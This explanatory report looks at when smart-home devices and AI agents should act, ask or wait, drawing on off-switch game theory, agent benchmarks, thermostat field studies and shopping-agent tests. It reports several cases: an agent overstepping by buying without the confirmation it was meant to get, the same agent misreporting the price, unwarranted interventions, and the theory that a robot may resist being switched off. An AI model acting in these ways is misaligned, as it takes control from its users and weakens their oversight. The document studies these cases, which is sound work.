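In the coffee example, a designer writes the rule. A more capable agent might work out for itself how best to serve its user, and could conclude that it should bypass her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such an agent would have a reason to leave her in control.

Their game has one person and one robot, whose only goal is to do what is best for her. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can let it proceed or switch it off. The action has a value to her of $U$, which may be negative and which the robot doesn't know exactly. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting beats the better of the other two options by:

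$$\Delta=\min\big\{E[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;E[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

The first term is the expected gain from the good actions she allows, and the second is the expected loss from the bad ones she stops. In the coffee example at $p=0.9$, these are $2\times0.9=1.8$ and $10\times0.1=1$. Waiting is worth 1.8 and acting at once is worth 0.8, so waiting is better by 1. Whenever the action could turn out either good or bad, both terms are positive and the robot does better to wait, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

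This amounts to the rule for choosing whether to act, ask or do nothing, assuming that asking has no downside and the user never errs. The argument weakens if either assumption fails or if the robot is certain. A robot that is sure the user wants an order gains nothing by waiting, and it does better to go ahead if the user might wrongly refuse. An overconfident device would therefore resist correction even though its goal is to help.

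Human error can also make waiting a bad choice for an uncertain robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In the coffee example, suppose the user makes the right decision only 60% of the time, whether or not she wants the order. Waiting is then worth $0.6\times1.8-0.4\times1=0.68$, less than the 0.8 from acting at once.

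They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action of value $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that chance rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions closely follow what is good for her. The second term is the value that would be lost through her corrections if they were random.

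Designers can't solve the problem by making a device unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about the user's wishes. When it was more uncertain than that, it deferred more readily but did less for the user, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

A later analysis, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. The best strategy for the pair can then include the machine avoiding the off switch, even if the person is perfectly rational. For instance, heating software might have a frost warning that the owner hasn't seen when she turns the heating off. The analysis also found that limited communication between the two can sometimes make the machine defer less rather than more.

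These results concern idealised agents, and a household product may also ignore a stop command because of an ordinary engineering fault. But they do support the practical conclusion that a device should defer most when it is unsure and its user is well placed to judge.

### How well do current agents choose?

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents built on language models choose well between acting, asking and doing nothing. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models control of a simulated Android phone with 23 apps. Of the 192 tasks, 42 had clear instructions, 86 had vague ones, such as a request to order lunch, and 64 had none. The agent saw the time, the place, the phone's screen and a log of the user's past behaviour, and had to choose one of the three options.

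The benchmark has four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The same situation can call for different responses, since one user may routinely order coffee when they get to work and another may not. Each user has a profile that the agent can't see. Another language model, GPT-4o, uses that profile to play the user, answering the agent's questions and accepting or refusing its proposals.

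The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for four of the models, with the easy tasks first and the hard ones second.

| Model | Clear instruction | Vague instruction | No instruction | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4 / 70.8 | 44.2 / 44.2 | 84.4 / 53.1 | 60.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 100.0 / 62.5 | 32.6 / 27.9 | 62.5 / 62.5 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.4 / 66.7 | 34.9 / 20.9 | 50.0 / 38.9 | 44.3 |
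| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3 / 20.8 | 25.6 / 2.3 | 68.8 / 56.3 | 37.5 |

When the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed on a vague instruction, it had asked too little in 66.7% of cases and had met only some of the user's preferences in another 27.1%. Operating the phone was rarely the main difficulty. Asking more questions didn't guarantee better results, since Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many as Sonnet and completed fewer tasks.

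Chen and colleagues also sorted Sonnet's failures on the tasks without instructions. Unwarranted intervention made up 60%, needless passivity 20%, errors in operating the phone 15%, and acting after a refusal 5%. The scores imply only 20 failures, so the last category is a single case. The 12 cases of unwarranted intervention, against four of needless passivity, reasonably suggest that Sonnet intervenes too readily, but these shares could easily change in a larger test.

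Other models acted too rarely. Qwen3.5-397B correctly stayed silent 73.7% of the time but acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action, compared with 70.8% for Sonnet. The related Qwen3.5-122B was the best at stopping after a refusal, but did so only 83.3% of the time.

Unlike the rule for when to act, ask or do nothing, a pass rate gives all these errors equal weight. An unwanted coffee order and a wrongly silenced alarm each count as one failure, although silencing the alarm may do the user far more harm. The simulated user also never tires of answering, so the benchmark can't measure how repeated questions could lead real users to approve requests carelessly. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may score higher.

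*SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, sets 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Almost all the tasks begin with a request, so they test how an agent interprets a need more than how it decides whether to speak up unprompted. Thirteen models attempted the tasks in two ways. In one, the model received a summary of the home and answered at once. In the other, it started with little more than a list of rooms and devices and could look up the devices' current state before acting.

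Looking things up helped with ambiguous requests, such as a complaint that the dining room feels like a steamer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of these correctly from the summary and 91.3% when it could query the home. A household device can check the humidity sensor instead of asking, which can raise $p$ without interrupting anyone. Models that answered immediately made mode selection errors more often, meaning they acted when they should have asked or asked when they should have acted.

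Even when agents could query the home, they struggled with automation tasks, which require setting a rule to run later. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the best average, completed 85.2% of all tasks when it could query the home but only 64.0% of the automation tasks. It did slightly better on automation tasks when it used the summary, completing 70.7%. The scores may understate how much these errors matter, because a faulty rule can run repeatedly when nobody is watching. Performance also fell in larger homes. With the summary, Gemini's completion rate fell from 95.3% in simple homes to 83.8% in complex ones, while the rate for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

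Training might improve the choice, but an assistant that learns from its own user's reactions will annoy her while it learns. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* by first training an assistant on simulated conversations with 1,000 invented people. The training covered five kinds of preference, including when to interrupt and how much to do without asking. The assistant then adapts to its real user on her own device. It treats an ignored suggestion as a sign that something was wrong, whereas the learning thermostats described earlier treat silence as approval.

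In one study, 34 participants each read ten short scenes from daily life and chose between responses from a personalised assistant and a generic one. They preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons. They often gave timing, or whether the assistant asked before acting, as a reason for their choice.

Xuan and colleagues call the 62% descriptive, not an estimate for the wider population. It is also weak evidence of how well the assistant suits an individual. The responses were personalised to invented people, and participants judged which response seemed more suitable in general, without seeing those people's preferences. In a second study, people who used a version that adapted to their feedback gave higher average ratings for trust and satisfaction than people who used a fixed version, but the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

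The simulated results also call for caution, because much of what the assistant learned about good timing may be specific to the model that simulated its users. The assistant correctly chose whether to interrupt 87.5% of the time when GPT-4.1, which had also helped to generate the training data, played the users. That figure fell to 54.6% when Claude Sonnet 4 played them and to 40.4% with Llama 3.1.

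## What goes wrong when devices adjust the home?

Researchers have studied heating in real homes for longer than most other kinds of automatic adjustment. One of the earliest cases is Mozer's house, whose software tried to minimize the combined cost of energy and discomfort. Such a house sometimes leaves people cold even when its forecasts are right. Suppose that warming the living room for an evening costs 60 cents, and that the software counts an evening spent in a cold room as a $2 loss. It then heats the room only when the chance that somebody will be home is above 30%. At 25%, it leaves the room cold, and somebody comes home to it on one such evening in four. If the software counts the discomfort as only a $1 loss, the threshold rises to 60%.

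Mozer ran his adaptive systems in his own home for several months. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports that he concluded such a house has to teach its occupants how it works, so that they know what to do when part or all of it fails. Mozer could work out why a room was cold because he had built the system himself, but people who bought a learning thermostat had much less information to help them do the same.

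### The first Nest owners

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 American households between February and September 2012, within a year of the Nest's launch. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when they came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they felt about it. Most participants were affluent and technically skilled, and 18 of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat were men.

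Most participants liked the Nest, largely because of its display and phone app. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of adjusting it. Participants were more divided on the learning feature. Nine said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, while eight said it learned badly. Many of the satisfied ones kept regular hours or rarely changed the temperature.

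One man was pleased with his Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to visit and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down, and the Nest began lowering it every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another owner had the opposite complaint and called the Nest "arrogant" because it didn't stay at the 75°F (24°C) chosen for that evening.

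The Nest also had a feature called Auto-Away, which switched to an energy-saving temperature if the thermostat detected no movement for about two hours. The Nest's only motion detector was in the unit on the wall, whereas Mozer's house had detectors in every room. One man working at home felt hot and found that the temperature had reached about 80°F (27°C), because Auto-Away had switched on as if he were out. He turned the feature off, but didn't trust that this had worked, so he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He still left Auto-Away off, because he expected the same error to happen again.

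These errors were hard to correct because the owners couldn't tell how their actions affected what the Nest learned. One man erased his first schedule, which he found chaotic, and started again with no more than three adjustments a day, so that the Nest would have less to record. Later, after he deleted temporary changes that had been added to his schedule, the Nest seemed to stop learning. He assumed this was his own fault and entered the schedule by hand. Another man thought he had made Auto-Away less likely to turn on by indicating too often that he was at home, but months later he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place to detect movement.

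It was also unclear whether the Nest saved energy, although most of the owners had expected it to. They usually adjusted the temperature for comfort, and the Nest learned from those adjustments. The phone app made it easier to use more energy as well as less. One man turned up the heat from his bed when he woke up cold, and he joked that playing with the Nest might have cost him an extra $300. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away sometimes failed to switch on when everyone was out. The study drew on interviews, diaries and the Nest's own records, and it had no comparison group to show how much energy the same homes would have used without the Nest.

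### What happened when owners stopped checking

For *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), Yang, Newman and Forlizzi returned to nine of the 19 households in August and September 2013, when the occupants had owned their Nest thermostats for 12 to 21 months. Most of the 15 people interviewed now used the Nest only to change the temperature directly. Many hadn't looked at their schedule or energy history for at least six months. Only two said they still paid attention to it in order to save energy.

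When the researchers asked everyone to look at their settings again, people in four of the nine households were surprised by what they found. One man had set his Nest to "Away" for the weekend, assuming this would save energy. But the "Away" temperature was 80°F (27°C), while his usual setting for an empty house on a weekday was 85°F (29°C), so the air conditioning worked harder when he went away for the weekend than when he went to work. Another couple's Nest had cooled their empty house over a weekend, although the husband had checked on Friday that it was in "Away" mode. In a third home, a woman said the Nest knew what temperature the family wanted at different times of day. Her husband then discovered that one of their two thermostats had no schedule.

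Yang and colleagues point out that these people would probably not have noticed the problems without the interview. The Nest worked well enough that they stopped thinking about it, so they missed chances to save energy. One man admitted he had "faith" in his thermostat partly because it was computerised and lit up when he put his hand near it.

The same paper describes a diary study of 16 people with ordinary thermostats. One woman normally turned the heating up from 64°F (18°C) to 70°F (21°C) when she got home. She once forgot, and realised only when her husband remarked, two days in a row, that it was rather cold. A learning thermostat could have taken those evenings as evidence that the couple liked 64°F.

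Both Nest studies concern the first version of the product, and Google has since changed how its thermostats learn and detect when no one is home. The studies are still useful as detailed accounts of how a wrong inference arises and why it may last, but they can't show how often the thermostats on sale in 2026 make these mistakes.

### Three later trials

Three British trials covered different kinds of automatic heating. Alan, Shann and colleagues tested thermostats that respond to changing energy prices (*It is too Hot*, 2016). Kruusimagi, Sharples and Robinson installed heating that predicted which rooms people would use (*Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system*, 2017). Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin followed households that received three commercial systems for controlling heating, lights and appliances (*Learning to live in a smart home*, 2017).

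| Trial | Homes | Length | How the system chose temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing prices | 30 | 4 weeks | From the energy price, using settings that residents entered or the software learned |
| Room prediction | 3 | 5–6 months | From predicted presence in each room and residents' feedback |
| Commercial systems | 10 | 9 months | From schedules, rules and remote commands, without learning |

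In the price trial, energy prices changed every half hour, ranging from 5 to 35 pence. Each household received a budget of £100 and kept whatever it didn't spend on heating. Ten households used sliders to choose a temperature for each price level. The other twenty had thermostats that, like the research system Squid, learned the relationship between price and temperature from residents' adjustments. When a resident changed the setting, half of these thermostats updated their model and then followed it. The other half kept the resident's setting for an hour before returning to the model.

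Alan and colleagues interviewed 26 of the households, and all were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf. Two complained about what it had learned. One woman came home to a house that was much too warm and guessed that the thermostat had learned to heat it at that price. The other didn't want so much heat at night. Both people's preferences depended on more than the price, the only factor the software used.

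A third woman, who had set her temperatures with the sliders, found her home freezing and thought the system had broken. The price had reached 35 pence, and the thermostat was using the temperature she had set for that price. She then raised her lowest setting. She hadn't known how her choices would feel when she made them, and had to find her limit by trial and error.

Some residents with a learning thermostat also thought it learned the times of day when they wanted heat. This misunderstanding was more common among those whose thermostat kept their setting for an hour. Keeping the setting for an hour was meant to spare residents the complexity of the software, but it may have made it harder for them to see what the software was learning.

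A "boost" button on all the thermostats helped by turning the heating on for an hour without affecting what the software learned. Residents used it on unusually cold mornings and left their normal settings alone. A similar button for cooling could have helped the Nest owner whose daughter came to stay. Yang and Newman recommend letting people mark an adjustment as an exception, though they warn that people may not always know at the time that it is one.

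The room-prediction trial ran from February to July 2015. Each room had an electric heater, a temperature sensor and a motion sensor. Every midnight, the software estimated how likely each room was to be occupied during each ten-minute period of the day, then scheduled the heating, allowing time for the room to warm up. One man often worked late in his lounge. After he gave up this habit, the heater still came on at about two in the morning. A couple came home to find all their heaters on, which one of them compared to arriving at "the centre of the earth".

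The software also sent notifications asking whether to heat a room when it detected someone there but had predicted the room would be empty, and regular reminders to give feedback. The three households received 3,059 notifications, almost seven per household per day, and opened 1.8% of them. They answered only 38 of the questions about unexpected presence, and 84% of those answers rejected the suggestion. Residents may rarely have wanted heat just because they had entered a room, or they may have answered mainly when they disagreed. Either way, the software learned little from the questions, and the residents came to ignore its messages.

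About 70% of residents' temperature changes happened at room temperatures where they would probably have felt between slightly cool and slightly warm. Kruusimagi and colleagues suggest that people often acted early, for example by turning a heater down before the room became too hot. Software that treats every change as a complaint about the current temperature would misinterpret these early adjustments.

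Residents with automatic heating reported feeling slightly more in control, on average, while it was following the software's schedule than at other times. They felt less in control when the heating did something unexpected, or responded so slowly that they weren't sure it had received their command.

The ten-home trial shows how people cope with automation even when they can, in principle, write the rules themselves. Its commercial systems didn't learn, so it can't show how well devices infer needs. After nine months, three households found the systems useful, five made limited use of them and were close to giving up, and two had rejected them. The three satisfied households had mostly ignored the advanced features and used the systems to schedule heating and check the house remotely.

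Eight of the ten households had joined the trial hoping to save energy, but Hargreaves and colleagues found little sign that the systems would save much. They also found that the systems could increase energy use, for example by encouraging people to warm the house before they got home. One computer specialist said his family used to set the heating and leave it for six months, but now adjusted it more often.

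### What small samples can show

A study of a few homes can establish that a failure happens and trace its causes, but not how common it is. The diary of the man who walked past his thermostat every hour explains more about lost trust than a satisfaction score from 1,000 owners would. But even if the nine households in the Nest follow-up had been a random sample, the share of all owners who would be similarly surprised could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 73%. They weren't a random sample, since they had all bought an expensive new device and volunteered to talk about it twice.

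Small studies can also miss problems. If a fault affects one home in four, a trial in three randomly chosen homes has a 42% chance of including no affected homes. With ten homes, the chance falls to about 6%.

Comparing designs is even harder. In the price trial, households whose thermostat kept to their setting for an hour spent an average of £30 of their budget, while the other two groups spent £55. The thermostat may have caused the difference, or those ten households may have had better insulation or liked cooler rooms. Alan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in savings, and they relied mainly on interviews because so many other things affect how people heat their homes. Kruusimagi and colleagues wanted to compare four versions of their system but had only three homes, and they say a rigorous statistical comparison was impossible.

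The price trial also lasted only four weeks, too short to show the loss of attention that the Nest follow-up found after a year. Its participants had a direct reward for using less heat, so they may have accepted colder rooms than they otherwise would.

### What the 2026 review adds

Korus-Du and colleagues' review of 541 studies helps explain why a thermostat can pass a technical test and still fail the people who live with it. They describe heating as a chain that runs from sensors and predictions, through the heaters and the building, to how people feel, what they agree among themselves and how they correct mistakes. Many studies check only one link, such as sensor accuracy or simulated energy savings. Few measure whether everyone in the home was warm enough over a long period at a price they could afford.

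The review identifies four tensions, including one between the conditions a device measures and those a person feels. An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the air around it. Someone sitting beside a cold window loses heat to the glass, and can feel cold even when the thermostat reads 21°C. Wearable sensors don't completely solve this, because many take readings from only one point on the skin.

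Saving energy can also conflict with staying healthy, so software can meet its energy target and still leave someone in danger. Lower temperatures and shorter heating periods reduce energy use, but in a poorly insulated home they can increase the risk of cold and damp, especially for vulnerable residents. Older people may produce less body heat, so a setting that is comfortable for the average adult may not protect them.

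Automation can also make it harder for people to understand and control their homes. It saves them routine adjustments but gives them new work, such as setting up the system, finding out why it did something and arranging repairs. Korus-Du and colleagues argue that people may be acting rationally when they stop using automatic heating because it infers their needs poorly or they can't get it repaired.

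The remaining tension is between fitting the heating to one person and reaching agreement within a household. The review isn't wholly independent evidence of these problems, since the Nest studies are among its sources, but it offers a way to connect these problems with research on health, buildings and energy poverty. It covers only heating, and its authors warn against assuming that cooling works the same way, because heat carries different health risks.

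### One room, several residents

If one person wants 18°C and another wants 22°C, no thermostat can satisfy both in the same room, however accurately it predicts their preferences. At any setting from 18°C to 22°C, the gaps between the setting and the two preferences add up to four degrees, so minimising the total gap doesn't determine which setting to use. Minimising the larger gap would lead to 20°C, but this would be a poor choice if one of them were ill and needed more warmth. Whose comfort matters more is a question of fairness and care that can't be settled with temperature data.

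What goes wrong often depends on who controls the device. One Nest owner programmed the schedule by hand because he didn't want the thermostat to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low. This may have saved energy, but his family's adjustments no longer affected the schedule.

In one of the trial's ten homes, a woman changed a setting by hand and her husband then changed it online. Neither knew what the other had done. This led to arguments, and she asked, "who's in charge?" They eventually abandoned the system. It had no learning software, so better inference would not have prevented the dispute. Usually one person, most often a man, had brought the household into the trial. In five of the ten homes, somebody was unable or unwilling to use at least the more advanced functions, and some of these people felt they had lost control of their own home.

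The room-prediction trial found milder forms of the same conflict. In one couple, the woman wanted more warmth and the man preferred to put on a jumper and save money. She sometimes used the app's temperature reading to prove to him that the room was cold. The app was on three of their devices, but she was almost the only one who used it, so the software would have received far more feedback from her than from him. In another home, a man turned the heating on through the app, and his partner found out only during an interview. A third participant often had his girlfriend to stay but hadn't given her the app. If she was cold while he was at work, she had to text him to ask for more heating.

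A shared system can also reveal things about one resident to another. The heating software had to detect whether the flat was occupied, and when it detected someone unexpectedly, it sent a notification about the heating to the couple who disagreed about warmth. These notifications let the woman tell from her office when her partner had got out of bed, and one showed that he had come home earlier than he had said he would.

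Korus-Du and colleagues recommend that researchers ask who can change the settings, whose feedback the software uses and whose discomfort goes unnoticed. They suggest shared permissions, feedback from several people, separate temperatures for different rooms and a clear way to settle disagreements. Separate temperatures are the most direct solution, but many homes can't heat rooms separately, and couples often want to sit in the same room.

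### When the thermostat also serves the grid

Energy companies also have an interest in home temperatures. Wind and solar power vary with the weather, which makes it harder to match supply to demand, so companies want households to use less power at some times and more at others. They can change the price and let households respond, as in the price trial, or adjust thermostats remotely, typically in homes that have joined a programme for this purpose.

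These arrangements differ in who makes the decision. In the price trial, each household decided how much warmth to give up to save money. Two households chose the same temperature at every price, and a resident of one said he was willing to pay more to be comfortable. With remote adjustment, the company decides when to change the temperature and by how much, within the terms the customer has accepted. Joining such a programme is also a weaker form of consent than confirming a particular adjustment, because the customer agrees before knowing the day, the hour or the temperature.

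Mozer's software counted both energy and discomfort. When an energy company controls the temperature, its interests conflict with the resident's, because the company bears the cost of supplying power at busy times while the resident bears the discomfort. Software that minimises only the company's costs will ignore that discomfort unless the contract makes the company pay for it or limits how far the company can change the temperature.

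The burden may also fall unevenly. If a company turns off the heating for two hours, a well-insulated flat might cool by half a degree and a draughty house by three degrees, to use invented numbers. The house probably uses more power for heating, so turning it off would reduce demand on the grid more. A company looking for the largest reduction could therefore choose the homes that get cold fastest. Korus-Du and colleagues warn that the best response for the grid may shift cold, costs or inconvenience onto residents with little flexibility. They note that demand peaks in the morning and evening because of meals, washing, school, work and care, which people can't easily move to another time. The review makes this point in general terms and doesn't estimate how many people are affected.

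In the price trial, one man was happy to let the thermostat take control as long as it was "very straightforward for me to override". Others coped with high prices by wearing more clothes, using blankets or lighting a wood stove, so part of any reduction in demand came from discomfort or another fuel. Some people also heated their homes more than usual when energy was cheap, which can help the grid use surplus power but may reduce the total saving.

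These were volunteers who could override the thermostat at any time and kept the money they saved, so they may have been more tolerant than customers whose energy company changes the temperature for them. Customers may also leave an adjustment in place because they are asleep, can't use the app or, like the Nest owners who had stopped checking, don't know that anything has changed.

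## What goes wrong when devices buy for people?

Automatic shopping relies on consent given in advance, as does letting an energy company adjust a thermostat. The customer approves a type of purchase, and software later places the order, often without checking whether she still wants it. A mistake costs her money, and she may have to return the goods.

Automatic purchases differ in how much the user decides beforehand. With a subscription, she chooses a product and an interval, such as a pack of coffee every 30 days, and the software infers nothing. A sensor-triggered reorder depends on a reading. For example, a printer orders ink when it detects that a cartridge is nearly empty. In a target-price purchase, she names a product and a price, and the software orders the product once it costs that much or less. A shopping agent may get only a goal, such as a birthday present for under $40, so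 it also chooses the product.

The more the user decides beforehand, the less the software has to infer, but her decisions can go out of date. A subscription delivers too much if the household starts drinking less coffee, and a target-price order may arrive after she has lost interest in the product. The printer may measure its colour ink correctly even though nobody plans to print in colour again. A shopping agent has to infer which product suits her, how much she will pay and sometimes whether she wants it to buy anything.

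### What Amazon's assistant can buy

In May 2026 Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping in the United States to replace its shopping chatbot, Rufus. Customers can use Alexa for Shopping in Amazon's app, on its website and on Echo Show smart displays. Some of its functions only prepare a purchase, and others complete one.

| Function | What the software does | Who completes the purchase |
|---|---|---|
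| Price alert | Notifies the user when a product reaches her target price | The user |
| Scheduled Action | Notifies her or adds products to her cart, once or on a schedule | The user, at the checkout |
| Auto Buy | Orders a product she has chosen when it reaches her target price | The software |
| Buy for Me | Orders an eligible product from another shop, using her main address and credit card | The software |

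In 2026, Amazon described Buy for Me as handling the entire purchase. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, published before Black Friday 2025, reported that shoppers had to approve each order. Amazon may have removed that step or described the feature more loosely. Users can also ask for a purchase directly by voice, and some can do so by text message. Tom's Guide's *Amazon’s new text-to-shop feature arrives ahead of the holidays* says a reorder by text goes through only after the user approves it.

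Amazon's Auto Buy needs the customer's approval only once, at the start. In Modern Retail's test, a shopper could ask Rufus to buy a set of dumbbells when the price fell to $25, but then had to tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". Amazon's software checks the price every 30 minutes. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, it orders with the customer's default card and address, notifies her and gives her 24 hours to cancel. A post on the bargain forum Slickdeals says she can cancel under "Your Orders" and can have up to 200 active requests. Technology site Techlicious reported the same 24-hour limit when Alexa for Shopping launched.

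A request stays active for up to six months unless the user cancels it. Modern Retail suggests that a user might forget about the garden tools she was watching and get them long after she stopped wanting them. The 24-hour limit protects her only if she sees the notification in time.

Amazon's assistant draws on a customer's purchases, browsing and conversations, both on Amazon's website and with Alexa at home. It can also store details about her family, pets, interests and diet. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer who researched detergent pods for her Bosch dishwasher later types in an error code, and the assistant already has the brand on record. It could get the brand wrong if she had been buying the pods for her mother. Customers can ask Alexa what information it has about them, and Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* notes that they can also review their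 interactions in a privacy dashboard.

Buying from other shops adds errors unrelated to the customer's needs. The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead* reports retailers' complaints that they had never agreed to take part in Buy for Me and that it let people order products that had sold out or didn't exist. Wang and colleagues describe listings that Amazon created by copying information from independent retailers' websites without their knowledge. Some showed prices and stock levels that didn't match the retailers' own.

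### How a reorder can stay wrong

Suppose a device orders a 30-day pack of coffee every 30 days. The household then starts drinking less, so a pack lasts 40 days. In a year, about 12 packs arrive and the household uses about 9. At $20 a pack, it spends about $60 on coffee it doesn't need yet.

Suppose the device estimates the right interval by averaging the time between past orders. It placed those orders itself, 30 days apart, so the average is 30 days and it keeps ordering too often. After a year, its records show 12 regular orders and no complaints. These data are self-confirming because the device's own orders make its estimate look right.

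The household builds up one spare pack for every four deliveries. If somebody notices and skips every fourth delivery, the supply matches what the household uses, and the gaps between deliveries become 30, 30 and 60 days. A device that averages the gaps would now get the right interval, 40 days. One that uses the most common gap would still get 30 days, and somebody would have to keep skipping deliveries. Software could also treat each skip as an exception and leave the interval unchanged.

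Users of Alexa for Shopping can tell it to skip a delivery or change how often one comes, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon just added 100+ new ways to use Alexa for Shopping*. This makes the mistake easier to fix once somebody notices it. A sensor that weighed the coffee could detect the change automatically, but it would still reorder a brand the household no longer liked.

The seller has less reason than the household to look for this error, because it has sold three extra packs. If the household started drinking more coffee instead, it would run out and probably complain or buy coffee elsewhere. Both the device's data and the seller's income therefore make over-ordering easier to overlook than under-ordering.

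### The $31 eggs

In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites through its own browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) reports that Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

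Operator ordered a dozen eggs for a user at $13.19, and delivery, service, priority and bag fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. It had misunderstood both what he meant by "cheap" and what he wanted it to do. It also wrongly reported the total as $19.68.

OpenAI said Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and acknowledged that the agent had failed to do so. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* had also said the agent would ask the user to take over when a task required payment details. Fowler had logged in to Instacart so that Operator could compare prices, and his card was already saved in that account. Operator could therefore pay without needing any details from him, which removed one point at which he might have stopped it.

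Wang and colleagues count this among 261 incidents in which a system went beyond what its user thought they had delegated. In the same column, Operator first misread a $13 discount on an internet plan as the full price. But when Fowler asked for the total cost, it found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. An agent that reads the small print could also save people from bad purchases.

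OpenAI later introduced a more cautious arrangement with Instacart. ChatGPT's Instacart app fills a cart, and the user reviews it and pays.

### When would people rather be asked?

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested how often shopping agents go further than people would allow. The researchers work for ZOZO Research, part of a Japanese online fashion company. They wrote 270 scenarios about buying clothes and booking hotels. Fifteen people acted as the shopper and decided, for each scenario they reviewed, whether the agent should leave the product, ask first or buy it automatically. They most often chose asking first.

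The scenarios started with a suitable product, a normal price, a return policy and enough information to settle the shopper's main worry. The researchers usually changed one of these at a time. In one scenario, the shopper cared about fit, but the page had no information about how the shoes fitted. The 16 models tested often bought the product anyway, even after reporting that the information was missing.

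In a follow-up test, the only change was that the seller had no ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro never made the purchase, two Gemini 2.5 models did so in 23% and 27% of cases, and the models most inclined to buy did so in 93% to 100%. Some models available in 2026 could therefore be cautious about an unrated seller, but shoppers couldn't count on it.

The models' general instructions encouraged them to buy, stating that the user didn't want interruptions and that a recommendation alone would leave the task unfinished. The researchers also varied the user's request in five steps. At one end, the model was told to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, and at the other, to simply buy the best match. Across these steps, the models held back only partly and unevenly when product information was missing or contradictory. The 15 people were playing shoppers whose profiles came from real purchase and review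 histories, and the real shoppers might have disagreed with them about when to buy. Two of the 15 had co-written the study, but leaving them out didn't change the main patterns.

People disagreed about where to draw the line, but each person was fairly consistent. After training on 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple program predicted her other answers with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Individual scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. What the program learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels, so a device that had learned when to buy someone's groceries might need to learn her preferences afresh before it booked her holiday.

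### What sways an agent's choice

An agent that has permission to buy can still choose badly. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in a simulated shop. In each trial, the agent had to look at two similar products on separate pages and put the better one in its cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten short sales messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and placed each message on the first product, the second or neither. Thirty people also made 50 choices each.

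The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of choosing a product, for four of the models and for people.

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Sales message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
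| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

Some of the effects that Cherep and colleagues call biases are what a shopper would want. If two products have the same rating, most people would prefer the cheaper one. GPT-4.1 Nano's behaviour is harder to defend, since it nearly always chose whichever product it saw first. Some sales messages, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", describe a real benefit, but "best seller" is weak evidence that a product is good. When both products had the same price and rating, a sales message raised the chance of selection by 55.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53.3 for GPT-5.

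The comparison with people is uncertain because the sample was small and, of the four effects on people, only that of the sales messages was statistically significant. Also, if some participants looked for the lowest price and others distrusted cheap products, their choices would partly cancel out, making people look less sensitive to price than they are.

Stating a preference greatly changed the agents' choices. When the researchers told an agent that the user had a tight budget, it tended to choose mainly on price and give other features much less weight. This may be too literal for someone who wants to save money but would pay a dollar more for a much better product.

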